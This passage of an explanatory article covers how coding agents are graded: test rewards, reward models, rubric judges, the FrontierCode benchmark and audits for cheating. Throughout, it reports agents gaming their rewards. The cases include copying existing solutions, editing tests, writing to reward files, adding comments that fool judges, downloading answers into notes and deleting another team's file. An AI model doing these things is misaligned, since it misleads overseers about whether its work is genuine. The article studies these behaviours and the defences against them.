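- if it rejects any correct solution, it loses one point for each wrong solution it accepts.

With six correct solutions and two wrong ones, a test that separates them perfectly scores 2, and a test that accepts everything scores 0. A test that rejects a correct solution and accepts both wrong ones scores −2.

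The paper also works out when a large number of imperfect tests can be trusted to rank solutions. Let u be the share of generated tests that are right, a the chance that a wrong solution passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong test. The researchers assume that a correct solution passes every right test and fails every wrong one. A correct solution therefore passes a randomly chosen test more often than a wrong solution does by

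μ = u(1 − a) − (1 − u)b

If μ is above zero, adding tests makes it more and more certain that a correct solution passes more tests than a wrong one. For example, if u = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a correct solution passes 60% of the tests and a wrong one 38%. But if u = 0.3, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the correct solution passes 30% and the wrong one 46%. Adding tests then makes it more and more certain that the wrong solution passes more of them than the correct one.

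The result assumes that tests are independent, which is doubtful when one model writes both the solutions and the tests. A model that misreads the task may write a wrong solution and a wrong test that agree, which raises b. Even so, CURE raised the coding accuracy of two Qwen2.5 models by 5.3% on average. When the trained model's tests supplied the reward for training another model, the results were competitive with those from human-labelled tests.

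Checks written by agents are often too strict. *Veritas* (2026) found that its generated checking programs mostly erred by rejecting correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes programs that enforce requirements that were not in the task. The agents had tested their checks, but in some cases only on solutions that met the extra requirements, and in others without confirming that any valid solution passed.

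### Passing without solving the task

Tests check only the finished code, so a pass doesn't show whether an agent repaired the fault or got the reward some other way, for instance by finding an existing copy of the solution or interfering with the tests. If such a method earns the reward, GRPO makes the agent more likely to use it again. The Qwen Team treats this reward hacking as a special case of false positives, in which the agent exploits a weakness in the grading instead of merely benefiting from a gap in the tests.

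The team reviewed its model's training runs after closing the loopholes it already knew about. Runs with most kinds of suspicious behaviour, including interference with the tests, passed less often than average. The exception was finding an existing solution, which occurred in 4.3% of runs. Of these, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all runs.

The team therefore added a monitor that checked the record of each run, including the commands, network use and edits, and reduced the reward when it found a suspicious pattern. Periodically, an AI reviewer examined recent runs for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list of patterns. The table shows averages over SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro, and the last row is the sum of the two above it.

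| Share of runs | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, nothing suspicious | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass, but flagged by the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The paper's introduction attributes the fall from 28.57% to 0.56% to both the task filter and the monitor, but the table compares training with and without the monitor. The total pass rate was almost eight points lower with the monitor, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse. Without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high during training even while the share of unflagged successes fell sharply.

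The same kind of monitoring penalised runs in training and determined which runs counted as "hacked" in the evaluation, so the evaluation would also miss any tricks the monitor had missed in training. The figures show that the model stopped doing what the monitor detects, which is probably a large improvement, but the true rate of hacking could be above 0.56%.

Developers can also remove opportunities for exploits before training starts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on another coding model, describes an agent used only to look for weaknesses in the training environments. The developers fixed what it found and ran it again until it found nothing more. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), tighter environments cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. That experiment tested finished models, so it shows that agents can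 succeed without the exploits, but not what models would learn if trained in the tighter environments.

A model that learns to cheat at coding may also start to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors.

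### How often do current agents cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often 20 models cheated as agents on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, though the two were released within a week of each other. The older Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

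Cheating here includes fooling a test suite, crossing a boundary the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

A low cheating rate may come from better training rewards, separate safety training or something else, and a high rate doesn't prove that a model learned to cheat from faulty tests. The situation also affects how often agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Their training was already over, so the difference must have come from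 what they saw.

### A reward model that predicts test results

A reward model scores an attempt and can replace the tests during training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) presents one that reads the full record of an agent's run, including the patch, and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the agent resolved the issue. Its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", so it can take any value from 0 to 1. Because fail-to-pass tests supplied the labels for its training runs, the model predicts test results rather than code quality, and it can learn the tests' mistakes.

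Researchers usually evaluate reward models by having them pick the best of several patches. Shum and colleagues found that this can be badly misleading. Two of their early reward models were almost equally good at picking, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with the first as the reward led to steady improvement, but training with the second collapsed.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A reward model scores eight solutions, of which six are correct:

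| Solutions | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.95 | +1.40 |
| Two wrong | 0.90 | +1.23 |
| Five correct | 0.30 | −0.77 |

These scores work for choosing a patch, because only the top-scoring solution matters and it is correct. They would make a bad reward, though, because GRPO uses every score, so training would make both wrong solutions more likely and five of the six correct ones less likely.

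Shum and colleagues therefore add two measurements. The first is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. The reward model that worked had an AUC of 0.764, and the one that caused the collapse had 0.669. The second is calibration, which is how closely scores match actual success rates. For example, about 90% of runs that score 0.9 should be successes. The average gap was 0.077 for the reward model that worked and 0.210 for the one that caused the collapse.

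Calibration adds information about the distances between scores. A reward model could rank every success above every failure and still give one success 0.99 and an equally good one 0.55, and training would then favour the first for no reason. A calibration error does no harm, however, if the reward model overrates all eight solutions by the same amount, because the average rises equally and the advantages stay the same. The comparison also can't show how much calibration alone matters, because the bad reward model was worse on both measurements.

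More training data helped with both. A reward model trained on 500 runs had a calibration gap of 0.481, compared with 0.067 for one trained on 100,000. With fewer than 5,000 training runs, having more patches to choose from could make the choice worse, since a single wrong patch with a very high score would be selected.

In the main experiment, Shum and colleagues added the reward model's score to a test result:

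- 1 + score if the patch passes the tests;
- 0 + score if it fails them;
- −0.5 + score if the agent doesn't finish.

A passing patch gets between 1 and 2 and a failing one between 0 and 1, so the reward model can't lift a failing patch above a passing one. It can still rank the patches within each group, which means that the model keeps learning when all of them pass or all of them fail. The researchers trained a Qwen model with a variant of GRPO and compared four rewards:

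| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 54.8% when tests and SWE-RM together supplied the reward, and 51.8% when tests alone did. The difference is 15 of 500 tasks and could partly be luck, but the combined reward also came first on the other four benchmarks. SWE-RM alone led to faster progress at first and weaker progress later, which the researchers attribute to errors in its scores. All of these benchmarks also grade code with tests, so the results don't show whether the code became easier to read or change.

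### Rewarding the way an agent works

A test-based reward gives two agents the same score for the same patch, even if one wasted far more effort producing it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that an agent can repeatedly call the same tool, or introduce errors and later repair them, and still get the full reward. An agent that carefully reproduces the bug but makes one small mistake at the end gets no reward.

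One study used a model judge to select better training examples. At each step, the agent proposed several actions or short sequences of actions, and the judge chose one using four equally weighted criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning, and avoiding errors. The judge could see the reference patch. A run entered the training set only if its final patch passed the tests. A model trained on these runs solved more test tasks than one trained on runs selected by tests alone, and it showed fewer unwanted habits.

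*SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses a more specific rubric as a reward during the run. An agent writes criteria for each issue, such as which functions a fix should touch and how many steps are reasonable. Such a rubric, like a strict test, could penalise a good solution that takes an unexpected approach. Neither method scores how readable or easy to extend the finished code is.

### Rewarding code quality

Robeyns and Aitchison did reward the quality of the finished code. Their score came entirely from static tools, such as Pylint and Radon, and from checks they wrote themselves. No model judge was involved. The tools look for problems of maintainability, security, performance and reliability, from unused code to unsafe handling of data. Each finding adds between 0.5 and 10 to a total W, depending on its severity, and

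quality = 1 / (1 + W)

Code without findings scores 1. A single low-severity finding (weight 1) cuts the score to 0.5, and a single medium-severity finding (weight 2.5) cuts it to 0.29. Correct formatting made up 20% of the full reward, the share of tests passed made up 30%, and quality made up 50%.

The researchers trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, with and without the quality score:

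| Model | Quality, without → with | Correctness, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.766 → 0.878 | 0.567 → 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 → 0.894 | 0.601 → 0.609 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 → 0.864 | 0.305 → 0.217 |

To check whether the model had merely learned to satisfy the tools, the researchers showed expert raters pairs of solutions by the two Qwen models, unlabeled and in random order. The raters preferred the one trained on quality in 78.6% of 159 pairs (95% confidence interval 71.6% to 84.3%). This is good evidence that a reward based on static tools can produce code that people also like better. But it covers only short programs by one small model, and nobody tried to extend the programs. In the paper's example, the better version has type hints and no unused import, which are differences a rater can see at a glance.

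The paper concludes that correctness did not suffer, but OLMo's correctness fell by almost nine points. The reward may explain the drop, because it doesn't require code to work. A program that fails every test but has a perfect quality score gets 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.7, while a program that passes every test but has a quality score of 0.3 gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.65. If the reward were T(0.5 + 0.5Q), where T is the test score and Q is the quality score, the program that fails every test would get zero.

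*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which a model rewarded only for quality produced empty code or nothing but comments, because the quality-checking tools find no faults in an empty program. The review found no well-documented study that used a reward model for readability or maintainability in reinforcement learning and then measured those properties with independent instruments. It also cautions that program length affects most measures of quality, and that no study of code it found controls for length.

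### Learning to please the judge

A judge's score can be written as

score = true quality + bias + noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this model, where bias means a preference for something such as long or confident answers. Noise makes training less efficient, but it has no consistent direction and tends to average out over many tasks. A bias that raises every solution's score equally disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average score. Biases are harmful when they favour some solutions in a group over others, such as longer programs over shorter ones.

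The Qwen Team saw the effect of such a preference when it trained models to build web pages. One type of judge read the code and looked at screenshots, using a rubric with about 26 items per task. Models trained with this judge wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team then built a judge that uses the page. A model plans clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and the judge scores what happened. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and scores on held-out tasks were higher. When the team used it to select training examples for another model, that model's result in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

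The rubric judge had looked reliable beforehand because its ranking of eight models closely matched the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.81 or 0.91 depending on the model used as the judge. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. Such disagreements can average out in a ranking of models, but they matter in training, which compares solutions one task at a time.

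Models can learn to exploit a judge even when it grades against detailed criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a study in which models added long evaluations of their own work that fooled the judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites another study, in which models learned to satisfy each criterion literally while overall quality fell, and proposes fixing a rubric's weaknesses before training. Both papers deal with rubric-based training in general, not code quality.

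*Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this by having two judges grade the same answers every 20 training steps. One judge supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different family. If the training judge just consistently gives higher scores, the gap between the two stays constant. If the gap keeps growing, the model is probably learning what the training judge scores highly. The researchers also count the criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge doesn't. As a remedy, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same criteria twice.

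The stronger judge can also be wrong, and the gap between the two judges' scores shows only the biases they don't share. In Moon and colleagues' experiment, comments claiming that the code was correct swayed every judge. If a model learned to add such comments, both scores could rise together without changing the gap.

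## How can tests and judges be combined in one grade?

Tests can't show whether code is tangled, and model judges are often wrong about whether it works, so a grader can use both on the same patch and combine the results. The most detailed public example is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories. The benchmark is meant to show whether a maintainer would merge the agent's patch.

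More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent gets the project's testing and style guidelines and a short description of the task, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Each task's rubric includes both tests and questions for a model judge.

### Six ways to check a patch

| Method | What happens | The patch meets the criterion if |
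|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | a script adds hidden tests to the repository and runs them | they all pass |
| Command | a script runs a command, such as the project's build or style check | the command reports success |
| Agent's own tests on the old code | a script runs the tests the agent wrote against the unfixed code | they fail |
| Adapted tests | a model adjusts the hidden tests or the code so that they fit together, and a script runs the tests | they pass |
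| Scope | a script, sometimes with a model's help, checks where and how much the code changed | the changes stay within set limits |
| Model's reading | a model judge compares the changes with a written criterion | its score reaches a threshold |

Injected tests are ordinary hidden tests, like those in SWE-bench. The third method checks whether the agent's own tests are useful. In the `page_count` example, the old code returns 3 pages for 20 results. A new test that expects 2 pages fails on the old code, so it can detect the bug. A test that expects 3 pages for 25 results would miss the bug because it passes on the old code. Many of the merged performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured* came with tests that pass on the old code. But a test can also fail on the old code for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that only the patch defines, so a failure there doesn't prove that the test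 is good.

Adapted tests are meant for tasks with many valid solutions. In the pylint task from SWE-bench Verified, the hidden tests fail every patch that lacks a function called `get_annotation`. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model change such details in the tests or in the agent's code, and then the tests run as usual. The model could also remove a requirement that matters. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment suggests that this risk depends on the instructions, because their model left unflagged tests alone unless they forced it to loosen them. Lu and colleagues don't report how often mutagent changes what a test checks.

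Scope limits can restrict which files a patch may touch, cap the number of changed lines, or require that changes stay inside one function. They catch the sprawling changes that maintainers complain about in agents' pull requests, but they can also fail a good solution that uses an unexpected approach.

The model judge reads the agent's changes. A maintainer who knows that the project already has a suitable function elsewhere can mention that function in the criterion.

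### Blocking criteria and the score

The maintainer marks each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. Failing a blocking criterion, which can concern correctness, performance or scope, would stop a merge. Non-blocking criteria cover things like style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. A patch that meets them all passes, and its score depends on the weights of the criteria it meets. In version 2.0, a passing patch scores between 70% and 100%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

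Suppose the rubric for the `page_count` bug has four blocking criteria. The three hidden tests must pass, the project's style check must succeed, the agent's new test must fail on the old code, and the patch may change only the file that contains `page_count` and its test file. The non-blocking criteria are that the code is easy to read (weight 3), that a comment explains why there is always at least one page (weight 2), and that the new test has a clear name (weight 1). If the top 30 points follow the weights in proportion, then

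score = 70 + 30 × (weight of non-blocking criteria met / weight of all non-blocking criteria)

Patch A, which returns `max(1, math.ceil(items / per_page))`, meets all four blocking criteria. It is readable and has a well-named test but no comment, so it scores 70 + 30 × 4/6 = 90%. Patch B pastes its loop into the export module, which breaks the scope limit, so it scores zero even though it gives the right answer for every input.

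Patch C omits the minimum of one page, but no hidden test covers a search without results, so it also passes every blocking criterion. If it is as readable and as well tested as patch A, it also scores 90%. The judge and the scope limit distinguish A from B, which the tests alone could not do, but C will keep its score until somebody adds the missing test.

### Identical output, different grade

One published task shows how a working patch can fail. It comes from jsonschema, a command-line tool written in C++. The agent has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for errors and warnings. It then has to use this function wherever the program prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and a blocking criterion requires the whole message to go through the new function:

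```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place. They would behave differently if the maintainers later changed `LOG_WARNING()`, for example to write warnings to a log file. The first version would then send the whole message to the file, while the second would send one line there and leave the other on the screen. Whoever made the change would have to find every place where this happens. This is the same kind of code debt as patch B's second copy of the loop.

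One argument against the criterion is that the instructions say warnings always go to standard error, so an agent could reasonably conclude that the two channels are the same and will stay the same. The instructions also ask the agent to encapsulate all warnings, which supports the maintainer, but they don't mention continuation lines. The penalty is also severe, because the patch scores no better than one that crashes. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would probably leave a comment and the author would fix the lines in minutes.

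Nobody seems to have checked how often this sort of shortcut causes trouble later. But for this task, a test could replace the argument about taste by swapping in a version of `LOG_WARNING()` that writes to a file and checking that the whole message arrives there. That works only because the maintainer can predict the change, which is rarely possible for code that is merely hard to follow.

### Trying to break the rubric

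Cognition prefers tests for anything a test can settle and uses model judges for qualities such as idiomatic style. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author puts the rubric through several trials:

- The author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Devin also looks for ways to game the rubric.
- The author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference solution. If it fails, the rubric is too strict.
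- The author writes four solutions meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to check that the rubric can tell better ones from worse ones.

An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review each task, and the researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves. The first two trials address both kinds of grading error. An author who tried to cheat on the `page_count` task might well write patch C and discover the missing test.

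The weakness is that the same person writes the rubric, the cheats and the alternatives. An author who takes a requirement for granted will probably satisfy it in every alternative solution, so the trial won't expose the assumption. Hyrax objects more broadly that all this checking only moves the decision about what good code is from one annotator to a group of maintainers and Cognition researchers. Several reviewers can make the criteria more consistent and easier to trace, but that doesn't make them objective. A useful test would be to have a second maintainer of the same project review the patches without seeing the rubric. Lu and colleagues report no such comparison, and METR's study suggests that the two maintainers would sometimes disagree.

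### Does it make 81% fewer errors?

Cognition's announcement makes two different claims about FrontierCode's accuracy. Lu and colleagues first write that its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Later, they write that it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than other leading benchmarks, and they define these errors to include both false positives and false negatives.

An 81% cut in false positives alone would remove far fewer errors than an 81% cut in all errors. Datacurve reported error rates of 8% false positives and 25% false negatives for SWE-Bench Pro. At those rates, grading 100 bad patches and 100 good ones would produce 8 false positives and 25 false negatives, or 33 errors. Cutting all errors by 81% would leave about 6. Cutting only the false positives by 81% would leave one or two of them and all 25 false negatives, reducing the total by about 20%.

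Lu and colleagues base the figure on an analysis of agents' runs, but don't explain who decided which patches were truly good. For a benchmark like this, the figure depends heavily on that decision. The zero for Opus 4.8's warning messages is correct if "good" means "meets the maintainer's criteria", but arguably a false negative if it means "does what the instructions ask". The claim may be true under either definition, and the rubric trials make a low error rate plausible, but the figure is too vague to compare with the audits of other benchmarks.

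### Scores from version 1.0 to version 2.0

The first version has three nested sets of tasks. Diamond contains the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150. Cognition ran each model five times at every available reasoning effort, averaged the five runs, and reported the effort with the best result. These are the average scores, in percent, at the launch in June 2026:

| Model | Diamond | Main | Extended |
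|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4 | 34.3 | 51.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8 | 16 | 37 |

GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on Diamond and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Opus 4.8's well-known 13.4% is an average of weighted scores, so it isn't the exact share of tasks the model passed, and it covers only the hardest third of the benchmark. Because the sets are nested, the three figures for Opus 4.8 imply a score of roughly 87% on the 50 easiest tasks.

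Claude Fable 5 broke the record on Diamond after one day with a score of 29.3%, according to a post by Cognition's Scott Wu in traeai's *A new top scorer just one day after our benchmark released*. Diamond has only 50 tasks, so solving one more task in every run can raise a score by up to two points, and small differences mean little. Using each model's highest-scoring effort setting also favors models with more settings.

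Under a rule added in version 1.1, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contains the solution (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). Version 2.0 followed in October, and Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares eight models on both versions. The table shows scores for six of them, in percent.

| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Difference |
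|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |

The difference between the 13.4% from June and the 45.5% from October doesn't measure progress, because the scores come from different tasks and rubrics. Even the same model scores differently on each version. If Cognition's own runs use the 70–100% scale for passing patches, a score of 45.5% means Opus 5.5 met all the blocking criteria in between 46% and 65% of its attempts. The October 27 comparison doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9 (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)).

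Version 2.0 is harder than version 1.1 in several ways. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files and change 89% more lines, and its tasks include 43% more blocking criteria. Extra blocking criteria lower scores even when a model is just as good at meeting each one. A model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, meets all of them in 60% of attempts if there are 10 and in 49% if there are 14.

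Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness, which Cognition defines as meeting conditions that an agent can infer from the instructions and the code. For instance, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Such criteria reward the judgment that maintainers want from contributors. But a thoroughness criterion can require something nobody could reasonably infer, as many tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro did.

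In 80% of version 2.0's tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition's reviewers often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and an auditing agent found a security hole in one merged change, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. On some tasks, the benchmark's standard is probably higher than the project's was when it merged the original change, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a maintainer would have rejected the patch.

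### Private tasks and a company with products to sell

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't end up in models' training data. This is sensible, since models from several companies could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory. But keeping the tasks private also prevents the kind of outside audit that exposed the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. Artificial Analysis runs version 2.0 independently, with three attempts at each of its 132 tasks and GPT-6 Luna as the judge. These runs can confirm or correct Cognition's scores, but they don't test whether the criteria are fair, because they use Cognition's tests and rubrics.

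Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells coding agents and trains its own model, SWE-2. The first result in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within one point of the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models in Cognition's comparison.

That drop probably doesn't mean that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the older version. Cognition trained SWE-2 from the open model Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 points on version 2.0, so the gains from that training carried over to the new tasks. It is also mildly reassuring that Cognition published the lower score, though its choice of tasks and criteria could still be biased in subtler ways.

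Cognition supplements such scores with developers' judgment. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* quotes Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, as saying "we trust no eval". Cognition has its most discerning developers use each new model for a day of real work and asks whether they would keep the code.

### Judges that audit passing runs

A model judge can also check for cheating after the tests have run. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as a growing problem for developers who train models on coding tasks and for those who evaluate them.

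Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, introduced such an audit after several incidents. In one, an agent called ForgeCode began its runs by writing itself a file of notes, and multiple times it filled the notes with a solution downloaded from the internet. Its team announced that a judge agent would review every passing run and that runs with reward hacking would score zero. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The team handles cheating by submitters separately. When one company hid encrypted solutions inside its agent, the team removed it from the leaderboard.

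Artificial Analysis applies the same approach to Terminal-Bench 4.1. Its judge is Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5. The judge reads every command the agent ran and every response the agent received, along with the task, the tests and the reference solution. A run fails the audit if the agent edited the tests, wrote directly to the file that stores its reward, copied the reference solution, or reported a required value that it never computed.

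Internet use is harder to judge. The judge's instruction is to "judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected". An agent may install packages or read a library's documentation and then write its own solution. It fails if it finds the expected output online, even if it rewrites the answer and also does real work. It passes if it searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself.

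FrontierCode 2.0 also has an audit, which starts with a scanner that applies fixed rules. It gives zero to any run that used the reference solution, opened the original pull request or fetched the project's own fix. If the evidence against a passing run is weaker, such as a download from a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 5.5 decides the case. That model also leads Cognition's version 2.0 comparison. Self-preference is less likely to affect a decision about whether a download contained the solution than a judgment about which code is nicer, but using a judge from another company would remove the doubt.

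Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) provide some evidence in *EvilGenie* that auditing works. They gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily cheat, for instance by editing the test files or writing the expected answers into the program. They compared three ways of detecting such cheating with each other and with human review. A model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while additional hidden tests improved detection very little.

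Audits still make mistakes, and when cheating is rare, many of the runs they flag may be honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 passing runs involved cheating, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. It flags 45 cheating runs and 19 honest ones, so about 30% of the flagged runs are honest. This is a good reason to let submitters appeal, and to require the judge to cite its evidence, as Artificial Analysis does.

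### Gate, weighted sum or audit

These designs treat the same patch differently:

| Design | Readable patch that fails a hidden test | Working patch that is hard to extend | Good patch that the judge wrongly faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of tests and quality | partial credit | partial credit | loses some credit |
| Tests as a gate, then a quality score | zero | passes with a lower score | loses some credit |
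| Tests and some quality criteria as a gate | zero | zero if it fails a blocking criterion | zero if the criterion is blocking |
| Tests, then an audit for cheating | zero | full credit | zero if the judge sees cheating |

A weighted sum is least sensitive to individual mistakes, including mistakes in the tests, because each criterion affects only part of the grade. However, it can give broken code a respectable score, as in the example from Harbor's toolkit.

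A gate prevents that, but it makes every mistake in a blocking criterion more serious. If a rubric has 14 blocking criteria and each wrongly fails 2% of good patches, independently of the others, about a quarter of good patches score zero. Blocking status therefore makes sense for criteria that a test can settle or that different maintainers apply in the same way, while the judge's less certain opinions should affect only the score above the gate. FrontierCode does this in part, but criteria like the one for `LOG_WARNING()` block a patch over one project's preferences, just as a failed test would.

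An audit leaves code quality out of the grade. It also covers only runs that passed the tests, so it can remove some false positives but can't restore a correct patch that the tests rejected.

Designers can also put cost above a gate instead of quality. Cognition trained SWE-2 with the reward

R = S − λC

where S is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, C is what the run cost, and λ sets the penalty for the chosen reasoning effort. Between two successful runs, the model learns to prefer the cheaper one. Readable code earns nothing extra unless the check for success already requires it.
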